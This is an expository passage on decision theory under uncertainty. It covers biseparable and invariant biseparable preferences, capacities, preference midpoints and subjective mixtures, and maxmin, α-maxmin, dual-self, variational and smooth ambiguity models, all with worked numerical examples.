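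The axioms exclude some people who have coherent probabilities. Someone who enjoys gambling may prefer an even chance of a prize to the prize itself, which violates Certain Prize. So does a mother who slightly favours one child but would rather toss a coin than choose that child.

The theorem does make advice possible. In Neth's example, an urn holds red, yellow and black marbles, and Ann would rather win a dollar on red than a dollar on black, so she thinks red more likely than black. She then chooses between an act that pays one dollar on red and two on yellow, and an act that pays one dollar on black and two on yellow. The first dominates the second, and we can tell her so. If Ann were probabilistically sophisticated, she would already choose the first act, but Neth's conditions allow her to have no preference, or the wrong one, so the advice can change what she does. However, the advice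 presupposes Alternative Prize. If Ann would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow, as people commonly do with Ellsberg's urn, no probability fits her bets and we have no basis for the advice.

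## Measuring utility without probability: biseparable preferences

Someone who makes the common bets on Ellsberg's urn may still prefer a six-egg omelet to a five-egg one by a definite amount. Savage's method cannot measure that amount because no probability fits the person's bets.

Savage's method also goes wrong for some people who do have a probability. Suppose two bettors each find 25 dollars for sure as good as a bet that pays 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The square-root bettor maximises expected utility with u(x) = √x, so the bet is worth ½ × 10 = 5, which is also the utility of 25 dollars. The cautious bettor has u(x) = x but gives the winning side of any coin bet a weight of 1/4, so the bet is worth ¼ × 100 = 25. Savage's method puts the utility of 25 dollars halfway between the utilities of nothing and 100 dollars for both bettors, which is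 right for the square-root bettor, but for the cautious bettor it is only a quarter of the way.

### What a bet is worth

Ghirardato and Marinacci (2000), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Separation of Utility and Beliefs*, look for the weakest assumptions under which preferences over bets are enough to separate a person's utility from their attitude to uncertainty. They want this separation because tastes stay constant while beliefs change with new information. A farmer who hears a forecast of rain should reconsider the choice between barley and wheat, but has no reason to change how much they prefer ten sacks to two.

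They call a preference biseparable, short for "binary separable", if some function V ranks all acts, never ranks an act below another that is no better in any state, and satisfies

V(xEy) = u(x)ρ(E) + u(y)(1 − ρ(E)) whenever x ≿ y.

Here u(x) is the value of getting x for sure. The weight ρ is a capacity, meaning that ρ(∅) = 0, ρ(S) = 1, and an event gets at least as much weight as any event inside it. A probability is an additive capacity. V must be unique up to a change of origin and unit, so u is cardinal.

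The condition x ≿ y matters because ρ gives the weight on the better outcome. If y is better than x, then xEy is a bet on E not occurring, and y gets the weight ρ(not E). The weights ρ(E) and ρ(not E) need not sum to 1. The cautious bettor, for example, gives heads and tails 1/4 each.

Many rules for valuing acts that disagree elsewhere have this form on bets.

| Rule for valuing acts | ρ(E) |
|---|---|
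| expected utility | P(E) |
| the Allais chooser's squared-chance rule | P(E)² |
| lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities | the lowest P(E) in the set |
| a fixed average of the lowest and highest expected utility over a set | the same average of the lowest and highest P(E) |

The Allais chooser and the Ellsberg chooser therefore both have biseparable preferences. The Ellsberg chooser gave winning a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, so ρ is the value already computed for each bet, such as 1/3 for red and 1/9 for black. The formula excludes people who weight the same event differently for gains and losses, as in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, but it still describes their bets when the outcomes are all gains or all losses.

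Once we know u, one bet on E gives its weight:

ρ(E) = (V(xEy) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)).

Changing the origin and unit of V scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so ρ is unique. Ghirardato and Marinacci call ρ the person's willingness to bet and concede that it is not belief in the full sense, since it can combine belief with caution.

*Preference for Verifiability* (Rommeswinkel, 2026) shows that ρ can differ greatly from the decision maker's probability. In its example, the outcomes are the megatons of carbon dioxide that a firm keeps out of the atmosphere, and the firm cares only about what it can prove to its stakeholders. It can prove that carbon certificates were plentiful, but not that its purchase of renewable-energy certificates didn't push other customers towards dirtier power. Suppose it puts the chance that certificates are plentiful at 0.9. Then ρ is 0.9 for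 that event, but 0 for the event that certificates are plentiful and nobody switched to dirtier power, however likely the firm thinks that is.

The separation does let us compare people's utilities. Suppose two people have the same ρ, and one of them takes the sure outcome over a bet whenever the other does. Ghirardato and Marinacci prove that this happens exactly when the more reluctant bettor's utility is a concave function of the other's, so that each further unit of the other's utility adds no more to the reluctant bettor's utility than the last. This holds even when outcomes are not amounts of money. The conclusion no longer follows if ρ differs. The cautious bettor, like the square-root bettor, takes 30 dollars for sure over the coin bet, but has linear utility.

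### Why acts with three outcomes stay almost free

The formula covers acts with at most two outcomes. For all others, biseparability requires only that V never be lower for an act than for another that is no better in any state. Suppose horse A, B or C will win a race, and an act gives an outcome of utility 100 if A wins, 50 if B wins and 0 if C wins. One person consults three forecasts and values each act by its lowest expected utility under any of them.

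| Forecast | A wins | B wins | C wins | Expected utility of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning paper | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 65 |
| Evening paper | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 45 |
| Radio | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40 |

This person values the act at 40. The lowest chance of any one horse is 0.2 and the lowest chance of any pair is 0.5, so those are the values of ρ.

Another person has the same u and ρ but adds up utility in layers. The act gives at least 50 if A or B wins, which contributes 0.5 × 50 = 25, and a further 50 if A wins, which contributes 0.2 × 50 = 10, for a total of 35. This layered sum is the Choquet expected utility that David Schmeidler introduced in 1989. The two people agree about every bet on the race, so their bets could not reveal that they value this act differently.

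Dominance allows the act any value between 25 and 50. The act is at least as good as getting the 50 outcome if A or B wins, a bet worth 25, and no better than getting the 100 outcome if A or B wins, a bet worth 50. Ghirardato and Marinacci deliberately leave this range open because they want a common core for theories that differ on complex acts. They also note that biseparability and probabilistic sophistication are logically independent. Someone whose ρ is a probability may still care which state yields which outcome in a three-outcome act.

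### Six axioms for one event

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues use this structure to measure utility in *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels*. Their 2001 working paper starts from a single event E, and *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* restates its axioms. An event is null if betting on it is never better than getting the worse prize for sure, and universal if betting on it is always as good as getting the better prize for sure. In the table, c(f) is a certainty equivalent of f, and A and B each stand for E, its complement, the impossible event or the certain event.

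| Axiom | Statement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | ≿ is complete and transitive |
| Dominance | if f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g |
| Essentiality | x ≻ xEy ≻ y for some outcomes x and y |
| E-monotonicity | if x ≻ y, then xAz ≻ yAz when A is not null and neither x nor y is worse than z, and zAx ≻ zAy when A is not universal and neither x nor y is better than z |
| E-continuity | if acts that depend only on whether E occurs converge state by state to f, and each is at least as good as g, then f ≿ g; likewise with "at most as good" |
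| E-substitution | if z and z′ both lie between x and y, with x ≿ y, then c(xAz)Bc(z′Ay) ∼ c(xBz′)Ac(zBy) |

Weak order makes a single scale possible, and dominance makes that scale agree with the ranking of outcomes. Essentiality guarantees an event whose weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. Without such an event, every bet would be exactly as good as its better outcome or its worse one, so we could not use bets to learn how a person trades one outcome against another.

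Dominance allows a person to be indifferent to an improvement, but E-monotonicity requires that improving either prize of a bet on E and its complement make the bet strictly better, unless the event that yields that prize gets no weight. E-continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference as outcomes change gradually.

E-continuity yields certainty equivalents only if the outcome space is connected, meaning that we cannot divide it into two nonempty closed sets with no outcome in common. (A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.) Any act f defines two sets, the outcomes at least as good as f and the outcomes at most as good as f. Weak order puts every outcome in at least one of these sets. Dominance makes both nonempty, because the best outcome of f belongs to the first and the worst to the second. E-continuity makes both closed. Since the outcome space is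 connected, the two sets must share an outcome, which is a certainty equivalent of f.

Connectedness also makes the utilities fill an interval, so there is an outcome halfway in utility between any two others. Amounts of money, grain or carbon dioxide form connected spaces, but the cook's six omelet outcomes do not, which is a limitation of the approach.

E-substitution is the main condition. When A and B are both E, each side is a bet on E whose two prizes are certainty equivalents of bets on E. On the left, z is the losing prize inside the winning branch, and z′ is the winning prize inside the losing branch. On the right, they are swapped. The person must be indifferent to the swap, because each position combines one win with one loss. If the weight on E varied with the size of the prizes, the swap would generally matter. When A is E and B is its complement, the condition links bets on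 E to bets on its complement, so that one utility function serves for both.

The six axioms hold if and only if there are a continuous, nonconstant utility u and a capacity on E and its complement such that the formula above gives the value of every bet on either event, and V respects dominance. The utility is unique up to the choice of origin and unit, and the capacity is unique.

### The preference midpoint

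We can now find the outcome halfway between x and y in utility without knowing u or ρ(E). Suppose x ≿ y. An outcome z is a preference midpoint of x and y if x ≿ z ≿ y and

xEy ∼ c(xEz)Ec(zEy).

To test a candidate z, we find a certainty equivalent of the bet that pays x on E and z otherwise, and another of the bet that pays z on E and y otherwise. We then check whether a bet that pays the first certainty equivalent on E and the second otherwise is exactly as good as xEy.

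To see why this works, write r for ρ(E). The left side is worth

r u(x) + (1 − r) u(y).

Since z lies between x and y, c(xEz) is at least as good as c(zEy), so the right side is also a bet on E, and it is worth

r[r u(x) + (1 − r) u(z)] + (1 − r)[r u(z) + (1 − r) u(y)] = r² u(x) + 2r(1 − r) u(z) + (1 − r)² u(y).

Setting the two equal and collecting the terms in u(x) and u(y) gives

r(1 − r) u(x) + r(1 − r) u(y) = 2r(1 − r) u(z).

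Because E is essential, r(1 − r) is nonzero and cancels, leaving u(z) = ½u(x) + ½u(y). The steps are reversible, so every outcome with this utility is a preference midpoint of x and y.

Let ρ(E) = 0.3, u(x) = 100, u(y) = 0 and u(z) = 50. The bet xEy is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. The bet xEz is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65, and zEy is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15. A bet on E between outcomes worth 65 and 15 is worth 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 15 = 30, the same as xEy. The next table splits the calculation by what happens in the outer and inner bets.

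| Outer bet | Inner bet | Weight | xEy gives | c(xEz)Ec(zEy) gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | 0.09 | x | x |
| E | not E | 0.21 | x | z |
| not E | E | 0.21 | y | z |
| not E | not E | 0.49 | y | y |

The two sides differ only in the middle rows, which have equal weight whatever ρ(E) is. Ghirardato and Pennesi (2018), in *A general theory of subjective mixtures*, trace the idea to John von Neumann's 1951 method for getting fair results from a biased coin. If you toss the coin twice and ignore the result unless the tosses differ, heads-then-tails is exactly as likely as tails-then-heads. An event such as an election cannot happen twice, so the certainty equivalents take the place of the second toss.

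The test distinguishes the two bettors. Let x be 100 dollars, y nothing and z 50 dollars. The cautious bettor's certainty equivalents for the inner bets are 62.50 and 12.50 dollars. A bet paying 62.50 dollars on heads and 12.50 on tails is worth 25 dollars to this bettor, the same as the original bet, so 50 dollars is the midpoint. The square-root bettor's certainty equivalents are about 72.86 and 12.50 dollars, and the bet between them is worth about 36.43 dollars. That is more than 25, so 50 dollars is above this bettor's midpoint, which is 25 dollars.

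The requirement that z lie between x and y is necessary. Ghirardato and colleagues give an example with two states, linear utility, and weights of 0.8 on the first state and 0 on the second. Let E be the first state, x = y = 1 and z = 2. The act xEz pays more in the second state, which has no weight, so it is worth 1. The act zEy is worth 1.8. The outer act pays 1 in the first state and 1.8 in the second, so it is also worth 1. The indifference holds, but 2 is not halfway between 1 and 1.

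### From midpoints to mixtures

Let w be a midpoint of x and y. A midpoint of x and w has utility ¾u(x) + ¼u(y), so it is a mixture of x and y with weights ¾ and ¼. Repeating this step gives every weight whose denominator is a power of two, and continuity gives the remaining weights. So for any λ between 0 and 1, there is an outcome λx ⊕ (1 − λ)y, unique up to indifference, whose utility is λu(x) + (1 − λ)u(y).

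We mix two acts by mixing their outcomes state by state, so the subjective mixture λf ⊕ (1 − λ)g gives λf(s) ⊕ (1 − λ)g(s) in state s. This averages the utilities of the outcomes. For example, the farmer's barley yields ten sacks in a wet summer and two in a dry one, and the wheat yields the reverse. If the farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks, the half-and-half mixture of the two acts gives about 5.2 sacks in either summer, because √5.2 is roughly halfway between √2 and √10. Planting half a field of each would average the grain instead and give six sacks in either summer.

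Economists had long mixed acts using the framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963, in which the outcome in each state is itself a lottery with known chances, like a spin of a roulette wheel. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries. In each state, the mixture's utility is the average of the two acts' utilities only if the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which the Allais chooser does not do. If two prizes have utilities of 100 and 0, the squared-chance rule values an even lottery between them at 25, while their preference midpoint has utility 50. Ghirardato and colleagues point out that the subjective mixture works for such a person because it averages utilities by construction. It follows the same algebra as the roulette-wheel mixture, so theorists can carry over axioms and proofs from that framework without assuming known chances.

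Rommeswinkel does this for the firm with the carbon certificates, because nobody offers firms lotteries with known odds over megatons of carbon dioxide. The mixtures allow axioms that distinguish a firm that wants proof of its achievements from one that wants to avoid proof of its failures.

### Other ways to find a midpoint

The simplest alternative is to find an event A with ρ(A) = ρ(not A) = ½. A certainty equivalent of xAy is then a midpoint of x and y. Faruk Gul used such an event in 1992 to derive expected utility with finitely many states. But a person who is cautious about every uncertain event may have no such event. The Allais chooser, for instance, gives weight ½ to an event of probability 0.71 and less than 0.09 to its complement.

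In 1994, Soo Hong Chew and Edi Karni allowed any essential event, but their mixtures no longer average utilities in fixed proportions. Suppose A and its complement each have weight 0.3, and we mix f and g by taking a certainty equivalent of f(s)Ag(s) in each state s. The better outcome always gets weight 0.3, so the weight on f is 0.3 in states where f gives the better outcome and 0.7 in states where g does.

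Another route uses tradeoffs, as Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker did in 2003. We fix two outcomes, a better one m″ and a worse one m′, as a measuring rod, and look for outcomes x₀, x₁ and x₂, all better than m″, such that

x₀Em′ ∼ x₁Em″ and x₁Em′ ∼ x₂Em″.

Replacing x₀ with x₁ when E occurs offsets the improvement from m′ to m″ when E does not occur, and so does replacing x₁ with x₂. Under the biseparable formula, each replacement lowers utility by (u(m″) − u(m′))(1 − ρ(E))/ρ(E), so x₁ is a midpoint of x₀ and x₂ in utility. With ρ(E) = 0.3, u(m′) = 0 and u(m″) = 15, each replacement lowers utility by 35, so if u(x₀) = 100, then u(x₁) = 65 and u(x₂) = 30.

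The tradeoff method compares bets directly, without certainty equivalents. But the measuring rod determines x₂, so to find the midpoint of two given outcomes we must adjust the rod until x₂ matches the intended outcome. The preference midpoint starts from the two given outcomes, but errors in the first two certainty equivalents carry over into the final comparison. Ghirardato and colleagues favour the preference midpoint for theory because it makes axioms shorter. In 2000, Ramon Casadesus-Masanell, Peter Klibanoff and Emre Ozdenoren used sequences of equal tradeoffs to characterise the lowest-expected-utility rule, and reached essentially the same theorem with more complicated axioms.

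*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* contains a shortcut that lets experimenters avoid the search for z. For any x ≻ y, if z ∼ xHy, z₊ ∼ xHz and z₋ ∼ zHy, where H is heads on a fair coin, then z is a midpoint of z₊ and z₋. The same holds for any essential event in place of H. For example, if the event has weight 0.3 and x and y have utilities 100 and 0, then z, z₊ and z₋ have utilities 30, 51 and 9, and 30 is halfway between 51 and 9. The experimenter needs only three answers but cannot choose the endpoints in advance.

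### When only one event behaves well

Ghirardato and Pennesi show that midpoints exist as long as the biseparable formula holds for bets on a single event E. The formula can fail for bets on the complement of E, and the person can violate dominance elsewhere. Given weak order, continuity and a best and worst bound on every act, the formula holds for bets on E if and only if two conditions are met. Improving a prize in a bet on E must improve the bet, and exchanging z and z′ must make no difference in the case of E-substitution where A and B are both E.

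Suppose someone values an act at its average utility minus half the standard deviation of its utility, with ten equally likely states. An act that gives utility 100 in one state and 0 in the others has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so it is worth −5. This person would rather have 0 for sure, which violates dominance. But a bet that pays x in five of the states and a worse outcome y in the others has a standard deviation of half the difference between u(x) and u(y), so it is worth ¼u(x) + ¾u(y). Bets on those five states therefore give correct utility midpoints.

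Drawing red from Ellsberg's urn can also serve as the measuring event. Suppose a person computes an act's expected utility under each possible composition of the urn, then averages the results after a transformation that penalises low values. The weight on black may then vary with the stakes, but 30 of the 90 balls are red in every composition, so a bet on red is always worth ⅓u(x) + ⅔u(y).

Without the exchange condition, the procedure can give the wrong midpoint. In one counterexample, prizes are amounts of money from 0 to 10 and u(x) = x. The weight on E is 0.3 when the better prize is at most 5 and falls gradually above that, reaching 0.28 at 6. Improving a prize still always improves a bet on E. But the procedure puts the midpoint of 6 and 2 at 3.84 instead of 4, because the bets with the larger prize get a smaller weight than the others, so the weights don't cancel. For 4 and 2, where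 all the prizes are at most 5, it correctly gives 3.

Two events may each satisfy the formula and yield different midpoints, so the utility we measure can depend on which event we use. For example, a person could bet on coins with u(x) = √x and on elections with u(x) = x. The midpoint of 100 dollars and nothing would then be 25 dollars for coins and 50 for elections. Both functions rank sure amounts identically, so we cannot tell from choices among sure amounts which is the person's utility. Ghirardato and Pennesi prove that two events give the same midpoints exactly when their utilities agree up to origin and unit, and they offer equal midpoints as an extra axiom for anyone who wants a single utility. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues derive equal midpoints from a stronger condition, certainty independence, which concerns mixtures with constant acts and also constrains how a person values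 acts with three or more outcomes.

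## Invariant biseparable preferences and what they assume

Biseparability says a great deal about bets and little about anything else. Someone who gives any one horse a weight of 0.2 and any pair 0.5 could value the act with utilities 100, 50 and 0 at anything from 25 to 50. Certainty independence removes much of this freedom by tying the value of each act to the values of others. It requires that if f ≿ g, then

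λf ⊕ (1 − λ)x ≿ λg ⊕ (1 − λ)x

for every outcome x and every λ between 0 and 1, where ⊕ is the subjective mixture built from preference midpoints. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced the axiom in 1989 for acts that yield lotteries with known chances, and Ghirardato and colleagues restated it with subjective mixtures.

The classical independence axiom allows x to be any act, not just a constant one. This is a strong requirement for a farmer who does not know the chance of a wet summer. Suppose barley and wheat seem equally good. Independence then requires the farmer to be indifferent between barley and a mixture of wheat and barley. But the mixture gives the same utility in either summer, and a farmer who dislikes not knowing the odds may prefer it. A constant act cannot provide this protection, because it gives the same outcome whatever the weather. Certainty independence therefore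 applies only to mixtures that do not hedge.

### From the axiom to two invariances

Write u(f) for the utility profile of f, which lists the utility that f gives in each state. An evaluation functional I turns every such profile into a single number. Ghirardato and colleagues prove that the six axioms for a single event E, together with certainty independence, hold exactly when there are a continuous, nonconstant utility u and a functional I such that

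f ≿ g ⇔ I(u(f)) ≥ I(u(g)),

where I has these properties for all profiles φ and ψ:

- it is monotone, so I(φ) ≥ I(ψ) if φ is at least as high as ψ in every state;
- it is constant-additive, so I(φ + k) = I(φ) + k for every number k;
- it is positively homogeneous, so I(aφ) = aI(φ) for every a > 0.

Some event must also have a weight strictly between 0 and 1. The utility is cardinally unique and I is unique. These preferences are called invariant biseparable, after the last two properties on the list.

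The proof starts from certainty equivalents. Every act f has one, c(f), so we can define I(u(f)) as u(c(f)). Dominance makes two acts with the same utility profile indifferent, so the definition is consistent, and it also makes I monotone. Since f ∼ c(f), certainty independence gives

λf ⊕ (1 − λ)x ∼ λc(f) ⊕ (1 − λ)x.

The right side is a sure outcome with utility λu(c(f)) + (1 − λ)u(x). The left side is an act with the profile λu(f) + (1 − λ)u(x). Writing φ for u(f) and k for u(x), we get

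I(λφ + (1 − λ)k) = λI(φ) + (1 − λ)k.

Both invariances follow from this equation. We set the utility of some intermediate outcome to 0 and mix with that outcome, so k = 0 and I(λφ) = λI(φ), which is homogeneity for factors below 1. For a factor a above 1, we apply the same result to the profile aφ with λ = 1/a. To get constant-additivity, we set λ = ½ and replace φ and k with 2φ and 2k, which gives I(φ + k) = ½I(2φ) + k = I(φ) + k. If the doubled utilities fall outside the range of utility, we first scale φ and k down, then use homogeneity to scale the result back up.

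So a person who values the race act (100, 50, 0) at 40 must value (50, 25, 0) at 20 and (60, 35, 10) at 30. The formula for bets is a special case, because the profile of xEy is u(y) everywhere plus u(x) − u(y) on E. Its value is therefore u(y) + (u(x) − u(y))ρ(E), where ρ(E) is the value of getting utility 1 on E and 0 otherwise.

All bets on E are the same up to the origin and unit of utility. A three-outcome act has one more degree of freedom, the position of the middle outcome between the worst and the best. For acts on the race that pay most if A wins and least if C wins, the values a person gives the profile (1, t, 0), as t runs from 0 to 1, therefore determine how that person values every such act. The person who adds up utility in layers values the profile at 0.2 + 0.3t. The person who consults three forecasts values it at the lower of 0.2 + 0.5t and 0.3 + 0.2t. The two valuations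 are both 0.2 at t = 0 and 0.5 at t = 1, where the profile is a bet, but they differ in between.

### Models inside the class

Let EU_P(f) be the expected utility of f under the probability P. The table gives the formulas of four well-known models for an act with outcomes x₁ ≿ … ≿ xₙ on the events E₁, …, Eₙ. The last column applies them to the race act, using the average of the three forecasts in the first row (a chance of 1/3 for every horse) and α = 0.8 in the last row.

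| Model | Value of f | Race act |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility | EU_P(f) | 50 |
| Choquet expected utility | u(xₙ) + Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₊₁)] ρ(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ) | 35 |
| Maxmin expected utility | min of EU_P(f) over P in D | 40 |
| α-maxmin | α · min of EU_P(f) + (1 − α) · max of EU_P(f), over P in D | 45 |

Here ρ is a capacity and D is a set of probabilities. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by a positive number, does the same to EU_P(f) for each P, and so to the lowest value, the highest value and any average of the two with fixed weights. The Choquet formula has the same property, since neither change affects the order of the outcomes, and utility differences stay the same when a constant is added and scale when utilities are multiplied. The Allais chooser's preferences are also invariant biseparable, since the squared-chance rule is the Choquet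 formula with ρ(E) = P(E)².

Ghirardato and colleagues distinguish subjective expected utility from Choquet expected utility by which mixtures leave preferences unchanged. A biseparable preference is subjective expected utility if independence holds for mixtures with every act. For Choquet expected utility, independence need hold only when the three acts involved are comonotonic, meaning that no two of them rank any pair of states in strictly opposite ways. For example, two fields of barley are comonotonic, but a field of barley and a field of wheat are not. A constant act is comonotonic with every act, so certainty independence is weaker still.

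### Hedging and the worst case

What singles out maxmin within the class is a taste for hedging. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* calls the axiom ambiguity hedging:

f ∼ g ⇒ ½f ⊕ ½g ≿ f.

In the earlier example, a person values bets on Ellsberg's urn by their lowest expected utility over compositions with 10 to 50 black balls. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 1/9. An equal mixture of the two gives utility ½ unless the ball is red, and since 60 of the 90 balls are not red, it is worth 1/3. Every maxmin preference satisfies the axiom, because if f and g are both worth v, each has an expected utility of at least v under every probability in the set, so their mixture does too.

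The converse uses the invariances. Take two profiles φ and ψ and let k = I(φ) − I(ψ). By constant-additivity ψ + k is worth exactly as much as φ, so ambiguity hedging implies that I(½φ + ½ψ + ½k) ≥ I(φ). Taking the constant and the factor ½ out of the left side and rearranging gives

I(φ + ψ) ≥ I(φ) + I(ψ).

Let D be the set of all probabilities under which no profile has an expected value below its I. By a form of the separating-hyperplane theorem, a homogeneous functional that satisfies this inequality has, for each profile, a linear function that equals it at that profile and is nowhere below it. Monotonicity and constant-additivity make that linear function an expectation under a probability in D. So I(φ) is the lowest expected value of φ over D, and D is the only closed and convex set for which this holds.

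Some Choquet preferences pass the test as well. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, recalls Schmeidler's result that they do so exactly when ρ(A ∪ B) + ρ(A ∩ B) ≥ ρ(A) + ρ(B) for all events A and B. The layered bettor's weights of 0.2 and 0.5 meet this condition, so that bettor also values an act by its worst case, but over a larger set containing every forecast that gives each horse a chance between 0.2 and 0.5. The worst of these forecasts for the race act gives A, B and C chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the act's value is 35. The Allais chooser's capacity meets the condition too, although every ticket in Allais's example has a known chance.

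None of this requires objective lotteries, and neither does the equivalent theorem that Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren proved in 2000 with equal tradeoffs. In a companion article that year, they built mixtures from bets on an event whose weight and complement's weight sum to 1. According to Ghirardato and colleagues, this approach uses a similar hedging axiom but a quite different version of certainty independence, and covers only some maxmin preferences. In 2014, Shiri Alon and David Schmeidler added another derivation for acts whose outcomes need not be lotteries.

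### Two selves

People do not always like to hedge. *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences* (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues, 2022) discusses an urn with balls of up to ten colours in unknown proportions. Most subjects prefer a known 0.5 chance of ten dollars to winning ten dollars if the ball has one of five given colours. But many prefer a bet on a single colour to a known 0.1 chance. If they find all ten single-colour bets equally good, and rank lotteries with known chances by expected utility, a taste for hedging would make the 0.1 chance at least as good as any of these bets, because it is an equal mixture of them.

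If we drop ambiguity hedging and keep everything else, what does I look like? Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that it always has the form

I(u(f)) = max over D in 𝒟 of [min over P in D of EU_P(f)],

where 𝒟 is a collection of sets of probabilities. They describe this as a game between two selves. Optimism picks a set D from the collection in order to make the value of f high, and Pessimism then picks a probability from D in order to make it low. Maxmin is the case in which Optimism has only one set to choose from. If every set contains just one probability, Pessimism has no choice and the person goes by the best case. Their proof is for finitely many states. Xia extends the result to infinitely many, and shows that we can equally let Pessimism move first, usually with a different collection.

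For each act g, let D_g be the set of probabilities under which the expected utility of g is at least I(u(g)). If Optimism faces f and picks D_f, Pessimism can push the value down to I(u(f)) and no further. No other set D_g gives Optimism a higher value. Suppose one did. By constant-additivity, we can shift the utilities of f and of g so that each act is worth 0. Then every probability that gives g an expected utility of at least 0 gives f an expected utility of at least some ε > 0. By the duality theorem of linear programming, there is a number a ≥ 0 such that u(f) ≥ a·u(g) + ε in every state. Since I is monotone and has both invariances, I(u(f)) ≥ a·I(u(g)) + ε = ε, which contradicts the assumption that f is worth 0.

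Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021), in *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, derive the same formula in finance. A risk measure is the capital a bank must hold against an uncertain loss. It is coherent if it is positively homogeneous and the capital required for two positions together never exceeds the sum required for each separately. Under mild conditions, a coherent measure is the highest expected loss over some set of probabilities. They prove that the positively homogeneous risk measures are exactly the minimums of coherent ones. Since a loss is a negative gain, reversing the signs turns this minimum of maximums into the maximum of minimums above.

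The leading example, Value-at-Risk, has all three properties on the list but does not yield an invariant biseparable preference. At the 99% level, it is the smallest reserve that covers the loss in at least 99% of cases. Someone who valued acts this way would give every event a weight of 0 or 1.

The α-maxmin model is also such a game. Each self picks a probability from the same set, and the person averages the two, with weight α on Pessimism's choice. Suppose the set for the ten-colour urn contains every probability that gives each colour at least 0.05, and α = 0.7. A single colour then has a chance between 0.05 and 0.55, so a bet on it is worth 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.2, more than a known 0.1 chance. Five colours together have a chance between 0.25 and 0.75, so a bet on them is worth 0.4, less than a known 0.5 chance.

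With α-maxmin, a person cannot be cautious about one event and bold about another. If α is above ½, the weights on an event and its complement never add up to more than 1, and if α is below ½, they never add up to less. Chandrasekher and colleagues cite a survey in which some investors were bold about their own country's stock market and cautious about a foreign one. The general form allows this. For example, it can put weight ½ on the lowest expected utility over all forecasts in which the domestic market has an even chance of rising, and weight ½ on the highest expected utility over all forecasts in which the foreign market has an even chance of rising. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, a bet on the domestic market rising and a bet on it not rising are each worth ¾, while the corresponding foreign bets are each worth ¼.

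The more the sets in 𝒟 overlap, the more power Pessimism has. The person satisfies ambiguity hedging exactly when every set contains all the probabilities that matter to the person's choices. If the sets share at least one probability, the person is guaranteed to like complete hedges, which are mixtures that remove all uncertainty, but may not like other hedges.

The collection is not unique, so we should not read it as a list of things the person has in mind. The preferences do determine which probabilities all the sets share, and the smallest closed, convex set of probabilities that the game can draw on. In 2004 Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci represented the same preferences by the α-maxmin formula over this smallest set, with an α that varies from act to act. But most ways of letting α vary violate dominance or certainty independence, whereas any collection 𝒟 gives an I with all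 three properties.

### Should caution depend on the stakes?

Positive homogeneity requires a person to be equally cautious about uncertainty whether the utilities of the best and worst outcomes are close together or far apart. The condition applies to utility, not money, so an expected-utility maximiser with savings and u(x) = √x can turn down some large bets, accept the same bets on a smaller scale, and still satisfy certainty independence. Whether the condition is reasonable depends on whether people should treat uncertainty differently when more utility is at stake.

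In one respect it seems that they should. Suppose a fair coin has given us the person's utility scale, and the person is asked about a bet on a candidate in an election. Their best guess is that the candidate has an even chance, but they cannot quite rule out a model in which the chance is 0.3. In the variational preferences that Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 2006, each probability P has a penalty c(P) ≥ 0, which is larger for less plausible probabilities, and

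V(f) = min over P of [EU_P(f) + c(P)].

Suppose the penalty is 0 for the even chance, 2 for the chance of 0.3, and infinite for everything else. If winning has utility 5 and losing 0, the bet is worth the lower of 2.5 and 1.5 + 2, which is 2.5. If winning has utility 100, it is worth the lower of 50 and 30 + 2, which is 32. The second bet's utilities are 20 times the first's, so homogeneity would make the first bet worth 32/20 = 1.6. This person ignores the less plausible chance of 0.3 when little is at stake and takes it seriously when a lot is, which does not seem unreasonable. Adding a constant to every utility raises the value of the bet by that constant, so variational preferences keep constant-additivity. Maxmin is the special case in which every penalty is either 0 or infinite.

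The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, can fail in the other direction, satisfying homogeneity but not constant-additivity. The person computes the expected utility under each probabilistic model, transforms the results and averages them. Suppose two equally plausible models give an event chances of 0.64 and 0.16, and the transformation is the square root. A bet with utility 100 for winning and 0 for losing has expected utilities of 64 and 16. Their square roots, 8 and 4, average 6, so the bet is worth 36. Cutting the prize to 25 cuts the value to 9, also a quarter, as homogeneity requires. But adding 36 to both utilities raises the expected utilities to 100 and 52 and the value to about 74, whereas constant-additivity requires 72. In this example, the person becomes less cautious when both outcomes improve by the same amount. An exponential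 transformation gives constant-additivity without homogeneity. Only a linear transformation gives both, which reduces the model to expected utility.

Constant-additivity also connects gains with losses. Suppose a person gives an event and its complement a weight of 0.4 each. Losing one unit of utility if the event occurs is the same as losing a unit for sure and winning it back if the event does not occur, so it is worth −1 + 0.4 = −0.6. Someone who is cautious about winning on the event and on its complement must therefore also be cautious about losing on them. Chandrasekher and colleagues note that many subjects avoid ambiguous bets on gains but seek ambiguous bets on losses, a pattern no constant-additive rule allows.

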